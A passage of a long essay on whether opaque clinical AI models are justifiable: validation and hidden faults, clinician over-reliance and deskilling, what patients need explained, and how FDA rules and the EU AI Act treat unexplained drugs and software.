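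Clinical knowledge can also suggest what to test. Ibrahim and Hudson imagine a woman with sepsis who takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. She arrives at an emergency department confused but without a racing pulse. A triage model that gives great weight to a fast pulse rates her as low risk, and her condition becomes critical while she waits. A doctor or pharmacist could have predicted this problem and asked for the model to be tested separately on patients who take beta-blockers.

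In 2025 Tanmoy Sarkar Pias and colleagues at Virginia Tech took this idea further by inventing patients whose vital signs showed severe or rapidly worsening illness. Models that predict deaths in hospital failed to recognise the danger in 66% of these cases. Ordinary test data contain few patients that ill, so a model can score well overall while handling them badly. The researchers found this fault by testing, but they needed medical knowledge to decide which invented patients a model should have flagged.

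Another failure appeared only when ordinary people used language models, so a hospital that tested only the software would have missed it. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the models named one less than 35% of the time, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important details, and others overlooked a correct suggestion. Newer models have since replaced those three, and they may ask better questions.

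### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

The pneumonia case suggests that an explanation can protect patients by revealing that a model relies on a misleading cue. Experiments with clinicians have been less encouraging. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems from written cases and X-rays. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when its output came with a heat map.

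The researchers had also built models with deliberate faults, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the clinicians were also shown heat maps, even though the maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. The gain of about 2 points from the heat maps had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that models could be biased in this way.

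An explanation can also make advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with advice that the researchers said came from an AI system. Some doctors saw the relevant part of the image marked, while others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the marked image were right 92.8% of the time and the others 85.3%. Marking the image did not help when the advice was wrong, as doctors who saw it marked were then right 23.6% of the time and the others 26.1%.

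Even an interpretable model may not help people catch its mistakes. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, volunteers used models to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see exactly how a model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its output, possibly because the extra information distracted them. Doctors might do better with a model of a disease they know well, though that can't be assumed.

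The people who caught the asthma rule had time to examine the whole model before it affected any patient. A doctor reading a heat map has only a few minutes to consider one patient, without any of the model's wrong answers for comparison. Explanations may therefore be more useful to the people who check a model before a hospital uses it than to the doctors who receive its advice.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

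Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured over-reliance directly in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they said was an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
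| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Ibrahim and Hudson cite a similar finding in pathology, where experts under time pressure changed correct assessments to match a model's mistaken advice.

Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

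In a trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored higher than either group. This supports Schmidt and Blatt's view that reliability is a property of a person and a computer together.

Some evidence also supports Lange's worry that doctors lose skill when they defer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without AI, the centres' doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months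 after it.

All of these doctors were experienced, and the drop is large enough to matter, since people whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to get bowel cancer later. But the study wasn't randomised, and doctors may have chosen to use AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the ordinary colonoscopies. The study therefore doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse, but it does give hospitals a reason to keep measuring how well their doctors do without it.

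### Whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over opaque ones "a lethal prejudice", because a hospital that chooses the less accurate model will miss disease it could have found. Rudin thinks hospitals can usually have both simplicity and accuracy. She argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple, so people should look for it before settling for an opaque one.

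The pneumonia project supports each of them in part. In the 1990s the researchers chose a simple model with an AUC of 0.77 over the neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86. London could fairly call that a real loss of accuracy. But by 2015 a model could be both readable and accurate. Caruana's interpretable model from that year had an AUC of about 0.86 on a similar task, slightly better than that of a random forest, an opaque model that combines hundreds of decision trees.

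In wider comparisons, complex models have also shown little advantage over simpler ones when the data are a list of facts about the patient, such as age, diagnoses and blood tests. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with more complex machine learning for predicting medical outcomes. They found no difference in AUC on average in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. Complex models did better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias.

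Simple models are harder to build for images, because no one has already turned the images into a short list of meaningful facts. Mirai is an opaque model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. In 2024 Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, built a much simpler version that scores the difference between the left and right breasts. For cancer within five years, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for Mirai. That is close for such a simple method, and it suggests that Mirai may also be responding to differences between the breasts. But the simpler version still uses a neural network to measure the difference, and a gap of 0.05 could mean many more missed cancers in a national screening programme.

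London and Rudin disagree less than their language suggests. He objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, and she claims that simple models are often just as accurate. For predictions from patients' records, a hospital has good reason to ask for an interpretable model first. For scans and ECGs, an interpretable model may be less accurate, and the hospital then has to decide how much accuracy it would give up to be able to inspect the model.

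### How likely a hidden fault has to be

In an invented example, a hospital can choose between an opaque model that detects 92% of cases of a disease and an interpretable one that detects 85%. Both have the same specificity, so they raise equally many false alarms. The opaque model might have a hidden fault that would cut its detection rate in this hospital to 60%. Suppose for now that people would have found any such fault in the interpretable model by reading it.

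If the chance of the fault is *q*, the opaque model will detect on average

92 × (1 − *q*) + 60 × *q* = 92 − 32*q* per cent of cases.

This equals 85% when *q* is 7/32, or about 22%. The opaque model should detect more cases only if the fault is less likely than that.

The threshold depends on how severe the fault is. If the fault would cut the opaque model's detection rate only to 75%, the chance of a fault would have to be above 41% (7/17) before the interpretable model was the better choice. People can also miss faults in a model they can read. If the interpretable model has a 1 in 20 chance of a fault that would cut its detection rate to 60%, its average rate falls to 83.75%, and the threshold for the opaque model rises from 22% to about 26%.

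Validation can change *q*, the estimated chance of the fault. Suppose the hospital initially puts it at 30%. The opaque model should then detect about 82% of cases, so the interpretable one looks better. The hospital tries the opaque model on ten of its own patients who have the disease, and the model detects nine. A sound model is about nine times as likely as a faulty one to produce that result, so the chance of a fault falls to about 4%. The opaque model should now detect nearly 91% of cases, so it looks better than the interpretable one.

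This works only if a faulty model would do badly on those ten patients. In the pneumonia project, a test on thousands of held-back patients would not have changed *q*, because the neural network would have passed whether or not it had learned the pattern about asthma. Suppose the hospital thinks there is an even chance that its test would reveal the fault. Then *q* can't fall below about 18%, however many patients the model gets right, because the model may have a fault that the test can't detect. If *q* had started at 40%, it could not have fallen below 25%, and the interpretable model would have remained the better choice however long the test went on.

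A hospital in that position would learn more from a different kind of test than from a longer one. It could try the model on patients no one has treated yet, on patients whose medicines hide the usual signs, or on invented cases like those from Virginia Tech. Doctors and nurses who know how patients reach the ward can often suggest which of these to try.

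## What patients and clinicians need to be told

If an opaque model has passed all of these tests at a hospital, a doctor there has good reason to believe its output, but she may still not be justified in treating anyone because of it. Durán and Jongsma's two doctors agreed that a premature baby had a raised risk of sepsis but disagreed about giving antibiotics. Before acting on a result, a doctor has to know what it means, whether the treatment is likely to do this patient more good than harm, and whether the patient wants it.

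Even the meaning of a result can be unclear. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. A review of models that predict it found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to follow the standard international definition, but most versions of it left out urine output, the part that best predicts how patients will do.

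Definitions of kidney injury that include urine output can still disagree. Suppose a man who weighs 70 kg passes 10 ml an hour for eleven hours and 50 ml in the twelfth. If the rule is less than 6 ml per kilogram over twelve hours, his limit is 420 ml, and he counts as having a kidney injury because he passed only 160 ml. If the rule is less than 0.5 ml per kilogram in each of those hours, his limit is 35 ml an hour, and he doesn't count because he passed more than that in the last hour. A doctor who reads "high risk of kidney injury" needs to know which rule the developers used before she can tell which treatment studies apply. The developers can tell her this without explaining the model's calculations.

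### The Explanation View and the Validation View

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two positions on when a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output. On the *Explanation View*, she is justified only if she has a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced that output. On the *Validation View*, she is justified if the model has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices have to pass.

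These views conflict over a model that has passed its tests but that no one can explain. Under the Explanation View an explanation is necessary, while under the Validation View testing is sufficient. Someone could reject both by holding that a well-tested result needs something more, but not an explanation of the output.

Holm defends the Explanation View for a large class of decisions. He accepts that good test results give a clinician reason to think a model is right, and that she may sometimes defer to it for that reason alone. But supporters of evidence-based medicine describe it as combining research with the clinician's expertise and the patient's values, so it often calls for *shared decision-making*, in which clinician and patient choose a treatment together. Holm argues that they can't do this properly with an output that neither understands.

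Holm's main example comes from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque model compares treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It ranks removing both breasts first and lists the side effects she can expect. She asks why this would be better than the alternatives, and her doctor can only reply that the model is very accurate. Holm thinks that isn't enough to justify following the recommendation, and most people would probably agree.

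### What the woman with breast cancer lacks

She doesn't lack the mechanism of the treatment. Any surgeon can explain that removing breast tissue leaves less of it in which cancer can grow. But she may not know what the model's developers counted as a good result. Suppose doctors can expect the following for a woman like her (the figures are invented):

| Ten years later | Both breasts removed | Tumour removed, then radiotherapy |
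| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive | 90% | 90% |
| No further breast cancer | 95% | 88% |
| Lasting pain or numbness in the chest | 40% | 15% |

A model that ranks treatments by the chance of avoiding further breast cancer will put the larger operation first, while one that ranks them by survival and then by side effects will put it second. Both models could be right about every figure. If a patient hears only the recommendation, she can't tell whether the model has detected something unusual about her or has applied a priority she doesn't share.

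Her doctor could tell her this without understanding the model's calculations. The developers would have to say what they built the model to favour, and have it predict the results of each treatment instead of only ranking them. The woman could then rank the treatments herself. Holm himself stresses that every decision about treatment depends partly on values. A patient might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she loves or because her religion forbids it, and the model's accuracy can't settle whether she should.

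She also doesn't know which facts about her led to the recommendation, and only an explanation of the output could tell her. If the model responded to signs that she had inherited a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of cancer in the other breast, her doctor could order a genetic test, and her sisters might want one too. She would want to know before the operation if the model had instead responded to a quirk of the hospital's records.

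The weaker the evidence for the figures, the more she needs those facts. If a trial had shown that women like her do better when doctors follow the model, she could reasonably rely on the table to choose. If the figures come only from old records, she has much more reason to ask what they are based on. So Holm is right that a bare recommendation isn't enough, but much of the missing information isn't an explanation of the output.

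### Chan's claim that good care requires explanation

Chan makes the broader claim that doctors can't treat patients effectively and with respect unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. A patient may refuse to believe bad news, and if she doubts it only because she knows too little, an explanation can help her accept treatment. It also shows that her doctor takes her seriously. When she has to choose a treatment, she needs someone who can compare the options with her. If the treatment makes her feel ill, she is more likely to continue when she knows why she is having it. Chan cites research in which patients followed their treatment better when doctors answered all their questions.

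But that research was about doctors' answers, and a doctor can often answer a patient's questions without being able to explain a model. Suppose a model marks a spot on a mammogram and a biopsy finds cancer. The doctor can explain what the biopsy showed, what kind of cancer it is and how the treatments compare. It makes little difference to the patient that no one knows why the model marked the spot.

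Chan permits "co-pilot" use, and the biopsy makes this case an example of it. Chan thinks a doctor may keep to her own judgement if she can't confirm a model's suggestion and still disagrees with it after asking a colleague. She may also tell the patient that the model disagrees and that no one can fully explain why, and let the patient decide.

Chan would also let desperately ill patients rely on an opaque model, under conditions like those for experimental treatments. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that good care *requires* an explanation. If a possible benefit can outweigh the lack of an explanation when a patient is dying, a large and well-tested benefit could presumably outweigh it when a patient is healthier. Chan's reasons show that an explanation is worth having, and that a doctor should give it up only for something better.

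### Whether the decision fits the patient's values

Sometimes a patient doesn't need an explanation of the output. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be there when her granddaughter is born in six months. Her doctor, Bob, would have suggested chemotherapy, but an opaque model recommends palliative care. Bob knows that the model's advice leads to better results on average than doctors' own judgement, and that its developers trained it to maximise *quality-adjusted life-years*, a measure in which a year of poor health counts for less than a year of good health.

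Suppose chemotherapy would give Alice nine months at 40% of full quality, and palliative care would give her five months at 80%. That makes 3.6 quality-adjusted months with chemotherapy and 4.0 with palliative care, so the model recommends palliative care, and Alice would miss the birth. The model would make the same recommendation if chemotherapy would give her only five months, but then chemotherapy would make her suffer and she would still miss the birth. Even if Alice knows what the model maximises, she can't tell from the recommendation which of the two cases she is in.

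Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a medical decision should be *justifiable to the patient*, meaning that it fits her values as well as the available options allow and that she can see why. They imagine a doctor who tells his patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. He may be right, and she may have good reason to believe him, but he has still made the decision for her.

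The ethicist Rosalind McDougall has proposed asking patients about their values first and giving the answers to the model. Muralidharan and colleagues think this would help but wouldn't be enough. A questionnaire that covered everything would be far too long, and a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. Patients' wishes also change. A patient who says she doesn't want six more months of suffering might change her mind when she hears that her daughter is pregnant.

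The example of Hal, the badminton player, illustrates the difference between justifiability and transparency. If Hal learns that badminton influenced the model's recommendation of palliative care, he may reject it as absurd, even though palliative care is right for him. It would help him more to hear that chemotherapy would give him six more months but could cause nausea, mouth sores and a loss of appetite. Hal loves food and wouldn't want to spend his last months like that. This is a good reason for him to choose palliative care, whether or not the model used it.

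Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a second program could propose such reasons. The doctor would check them against the medical facts, and the patient would compare them with her values. Lim and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, compare the second program to a skilled speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. He can make almost anything sound convincing, so his arguments give a patient little reason to trust the doctor.

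The danger is smaller when someone can check the reasons. Doctors know from long experience that chemotherapy can cause mouth sores, but the claim that it would give Hal only six more months is a prediction. He should rely on it only if someone has tested such predictions. Doctors can therefore justify a decision to a patient without explaining the model, but only if the model has been validated.

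Sometimes neither the doctor nor a program will find a medical reason for what the model recommends. The doctor can then offer only the model's record, for example that patients like this one lived longer in a trial when doctors followed the model. That may be enough for a patient who mainly wants to live longer. It wouldn't be enough for Alice unless the trial also showed how many patients lived for at least six months.

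### The case against requiring explanations

In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva opposes rules that would allow only explainable models in medicine. To give informed consent, patients need to know the risks and benefits of a treatment and its alternatives, but doctors don't have to explain how lithium works before prescribing it. Da Silva thinks patients should be told that a model is opaque, and told about any odd results from testing, so they can decide whether to rely on it.

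Da Silva is mainly answering the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. Maclure accepts that human minds are opaque too, but he says courts and health systems have procedures that bring out the reasons for human decisions and let people challenge them. He sees nothing similar for opaque models. Da Silva replies that medicine already has such procedures. Ethics boards review trials, regulators examine safety and effectiveness, public health systems decide what to pay for, and professional bodies issue guidelines. All of them can give reasons for using a model without explaining its outputs.

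This is a good answer to someone who asks why a hospital may use the model. It doesn't answer Alice, because she can't learn from a regulator's reasons for approving a model whether chemotherapy would keep her alive until the birth. She needs information about her own options, which needn't include an explanation of the model.

Da Silva also imagines a model that has done well for a long time with many kinds of patients, and whose advice leads to better health than the average doctor's. Software then suggests that the model relies on strange inputs. Da Silva would investigate but keep using it, which seems right with that much evidence. The pneumonia researchers were also right to abandon their network, because no one had tested what would happen if doctors followed its predictions. Da Silva claims to have defended opaque models at least for lower-risk uses, which wouldn't include deciding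 whether to remove a woman's breasts.

### When accuracy isn't enough

*When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* argues that an opaque model should be at least as accurate as doctors, but that accuracy alone will rarely justify using it. Whether its use is justified also depends on how serious and urgent the decision is, what kind of decision it is, and what part people play in it.

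In one of the paper's cases, a woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. A model recommends a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, though no one can say why it works. Her doctor suggests another that works for 50% and that he can explain. After ten years without answers, she might care more about an explanation than about the extra 20 percentage points. Women with endometriosis, a common cause of such pain, wait 6.6 years on average for a diagnosis, and many women with chronic pain say that doctors didn't believe them.

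Her choice is easy to respect because she can change her mind. If one treatment fails, she can try the other. If their chances of success are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will work, whichever she tries first. The woman with breast cancer can't try one operation and then go back.

A serious illness makes accuracy more valuable, but it also gives the patient a stronger claim to take part in the decision. Which matters more often depends on how much time there is to decide. Huntington's disease is fatal, but people usually live for 15 to 20 years after it begins, so a doctor has time to discuss a recommendation that no one can explain. In an emergency, doctors often treat patients without discussing the options or getting consent, so it would be odd to forbid them from using an accurate model because no one can explain it.

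A model used to allocate scarce donor livers might predict very accurately who would live longest with a transplant, but a patient low on the list will ask whether the ranking is fair, and accurate predictions don't show that it is. The paper is more willing to accept opaque models in remote areas, where the alternative may be no care at all.

### What clinicians gain from reasons

Clinicians have their own interest in explanations. Lim and colleagues say a doctor practises *critical engagement* when she examines a model's reasons as she would a colleague's and then decides whether to change her mind. In one of their examples, a doctor prefers one treatment but a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked. She changes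 the treatment, and she will know about the disease next time.

If the model were opaque, the doctor would have to choose between her own judgement, which is probably worse, and a recommendation she doesn't understand. Lim and colleagues think that deferring may sacrifice some of her integrity, because she would be acting against her convictions. This seems too strong. A doctor who defers because a model has a better record is acting on her own judgement, as she does when she accepts a pathologist's report that contradicts her diagnosis.

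The argument from learning is better. An explanation can also help when doctor and model agree. An experienced nurse may sense, without being able to say why, that a patient's heart is about to stop. If a model points to a particular breathing pattern, she can watch for it and teach others to do the same. Similarly, Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient, and that the best reason to look for causes is to improve care for later ones.

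Lim and colleagues say the value of critical engagement has to be weighed against other things, such as the greater accuracy of an opaque model or the time it takes to think about reasons, so they don't conclude that hospitals must use transparent models. They cite a study of children whose hearts had stopped, in which each extra minute before help arrived was associated with 12% lower odds of surviving to leave hospital. At that rate, a five-minute delay would nearly halve the odds.

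Clinicians differ about how much this matters. In interviews that Lim and colleagues cite, some emergency staff wanted to know why a model had made a diagnosis so they could decide whether to do more tests. Emergency clinicians in another study raised fewer concerns about transparency, and pathologists in a third thought it less important.

### What patients say they want

Chan quotes a stem cell transplant survivor who said that not everyone wants a lot of information, but that when doctors gave too little, it felt as if they were hiding something. He also quotes researchers who write that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits she doesn't know an answer and promises to look into it than in one who dismisses the question. A doctor using an opaque model can admit that she doesn't know why it made its recommendation. She can't promise to find out, but she can offer to look up how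 well the model has done with similar patients.

These remarks don't show what patients would choose if an explanation meant less accuracy. Da Silva writes that many patients want the most accurate tools. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* predicts that some will prefer an explanation, such as people with acne who have tried several products without success. They may not trust a recommendation that no one can explain, and a slightly better treatment won't help them if they stop using it.

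The same paper says that researchers may need to ask women with chronic pain how they would decide. It also cites a study in which people were concerned about using opaque AI to allocate donated livers. But someone can be concerned about a model and still prefer it to a less accurate one. To find out which people prefer, researchers would have to offer them both and tell them how often each is right.

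A doctor would learn little about an individual patient from even a good survey. The woman with pelvic pain might prefer an explanation even if most of the public would not, so her doctor should ask her.

### A screening result, a triage score and an operation

Ibrahim and Hudson propose that the duty to explain should grow with the harm a model could do. It should also be greater when a decision is hard to reverse, when patients are vulnerable, and when clinicians have less freedom to overrule the model. They say a meaningful explanation should name the main clinical facts behind the output, give the reasoning in medical terms, and state how reliable the model is for similar patients. Testing can establish that reliability even for an opaque model.

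Three uses of a model show how much the answer can vary:

| | Screening result | Triage score | Recommendation to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what happens next? | Patient and doctor | Staff | Patient and doctor |
| How long do they have? | Days or weeks | Minutes | Usually days |
| Can they check the result first? | Usually, if it is a flag | Partly, by examining the patient | Sometimes |
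| Can they undo a mistake? | Often | Not if a delay has done harm | No |

A woman whose screening mammogram is flagged mainly needs to know how likely the flag is to be right and what happens next. In the earlier screening example, 99 of 108 flags were false, so her doctor should tell her that she probably doesn't have cancer and that another scan or a biopsy will help to find out. If a biopsy finds cancer, her doctor will be able to explain that result to her. An all-clear needs more care because no one will follow it up. A woman who gets one should be told that the model and the radiologist can both miss a cancer, and that she should come back if she finds a lump.

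People disagree most about triage. Ibrahim and Hudson put it among the uses that most need an explanation, while *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* treats urgency as a reason to accept an accurate model without one. During triage there is no time for a full explanation, and the patient isn't choosing a treatment. But the nurse should know what the model tends to miss, such as sepsis in someone whose medicine slows the heart, and she should be free to move a patient up the queue. The patient should know to tell someone if he feels worse. If he comes to harm while he waits, he or his family will want to know why, and the hospital will struggle to answer if no one can find out why the model scored him low.

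The man whose doctor recommends exploratory surgery needs the most information, because he has to make the decision and no one can undo the operation. His doctor should tell him what the surgeon would be looking for, how often surgeons found something treatable in patients like him, how many of those patients the operation harmed, and what is likely to happen if he waits. She should also tell him that no one can explain the model's recommendation, and whether she would have recommended surgery without it. If a scan could show the same thing as the operation, he should have the scan first, since it is safer and might give her a reason for surgery that she can explain to him.

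## What the law asks of unexplained drugs and unexplained software

The man's doctor can't tell him how often surgeons found something treatable unless someone has collected the figures. American law requires companies to collect figures like these before they sell a new drug. Its requirements for software companies depend on the kind of data a program uses and on whether a clinician can check the basis of the program's advice.

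### Approving a drug that no one can explain

Since 1962, companies have had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The legal standard is "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. In these studies, researchers compare the drug with a control, usually a placebo or an established treatment, and take steps to limit bias.

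The FDA has traditionally wanted two of these studies. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in both. Since 1997 the agency has also been able to accept one study with confirmatory evidence, which can include evidence of how the drug works. An explanation can therefore replace some of the trial evidence, but a company with good enough trials doesn't need to explain how its drug works.

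If no one knows how a drug works, FDA rules require its label to say so. The label for lithium reads, "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown." It also warns that poisonous levels are close to effective ones.

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others. A patient can therefore receive an approved drug for a condition in which no one has tested it properly.

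### Software that clinicians can check

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as an ECG.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses, single test results and published guidelines.
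3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explained in 2022 how it interprets these criteria. According to the law firm Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, critics complained that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the Act. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. This guidance isn't binding, but its examples show where the agency draws the line:

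| What the software does | Does the FDA treat it as a device? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits each guideline | No | The clinician can check the guidelines |
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | Only one answer is clinically appropriate |
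| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Marks suspicious areas on a scan | Yes | It analyses an image |

The second row reflects a change from the 2022 guidance, under which software that gave a single answer or a risk score usually counted as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

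Some of this software would count as a device even if anyone could follow its every step. The collapsed-lung model, the mammogram readers and the ECG models are devices because of the data they analyse. A sepsis alarm is a device even if it only adds up a few weighted factors, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review its reasons and is more likely to follow it without question.

Opacity matters most for programs that work from a patient's record when the clinician has time to think. The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. Clinicians should also be able to see which facts about the patient the software used and whether any were missing.

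One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's written report. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance, but it fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell which information it uses or which variables most influenced a recommendation. They also don't know whether the developers tested it on separate data, or how the cases varied in things like breast density and ethnicity.

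The company could fix the first two problems by publishing more about the program. To fix the third, it would need at least a partial explanation of each output. It might add a post-hoc list of important variables, but the guidance sets no standard for how closely such a list has to match what the model did. A company might therefore escape regulation by adding a plausible but misleading explanation, and patients would then be worse off than with an opaque program that the FDA had reviewed.

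### What happens to an opaque program

A company can still sell a program that fails the fourth criterion, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and the company has to meet the requirements for its level of risk. The FDA would probably treat the model that recommended exploratory surgery this way. It works from typed symptoms, so it may meet the first two criteria, but the man's doctor can't review the basis of its advice.

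The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. It exempts most low-risk devices from review before sale. For most moderate-risk devices, the company has to show that its product is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. If a device is new but not especially dangerous, the company can ask the FDA to create a category for it. High-risk devices need full approval, the closest equivalent to drug approval. Even for these, the law lets the FDA consider a wider range of evidence than it could for a drug, including well-documented case histories.

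Most AI devices have reached the market by the equivalence route, and few of the FDA's published summaries describe a randomised trial. Comparing each product with an earlier one can also lower standards over time. Suppose reviewers accept a new model if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the earlier model's. If the first model detects 90% of cases, the fifth one after it could detect only 80%, even though each was acceptable when compared with the one before.

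New kinds of device can face a harder test. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks for eye damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In the company's study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program detected about 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The study is good evidence that the program can find the disease, but it didn't measure whether fewer patients lost their sight. To sell a drug for the same disease, a company would have had to show that the drug helped patients' eyes.

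The law firm Sheppard Mullin reports in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) that on 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The withdrawal didn't change the legal requirements, but companies now have less official advice on how to meet them.

### Information and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include most medical AI, because European device law already requires an independent body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

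Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions that come with it must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the circumstances in which it could become dangerous. They must also include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". On the most natural reading, a company may sell an opaque model if it tells hospitals enough to use the model safely.

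Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, overrule it and stop it. They also have to be aware that people tend to over-rely on automated systems. This is sensible, but being able to overrule a model doesn't guarantee that people will do it when they should. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were free to reject any suggestion, but they often followed wrong ones.

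Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system, including what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Desmoulin (2024), in *The black box and the physician*, mentions this right when describing how the Act applies to medical devices. But the right covers only systems on a separate list of uses in Annex III of the Act, and being a medical device doesn't put a system on that list. The man considering surgery would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article. A patient ranked by a model in an emergency department might have one, because the list includes emergency triage.

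Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product laws. The later date applies to AI in medical devices, as the law firm White & Case confirms in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older model for years without the information Article 13 requires, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

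The rules for devices may also become weaker before they take effect. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where developers may skip parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, because device law protects people at least as well. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further. According to an expert quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, it would give device law precedence over the Act.

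Campaigners and industry disagree about whether this would harm patients. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that a similar plan would leave medical AI "high-risk" in name only. MedTech Europe, an industry body, replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that device law already requires companies to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor products after sale. That plan failed, and MedTech Europe now wants the change made through the reform of device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee has backed removing duties that appear in both laws, but the committee also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

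### When software makes the decision alone

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers a narrower set of cases. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but they can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

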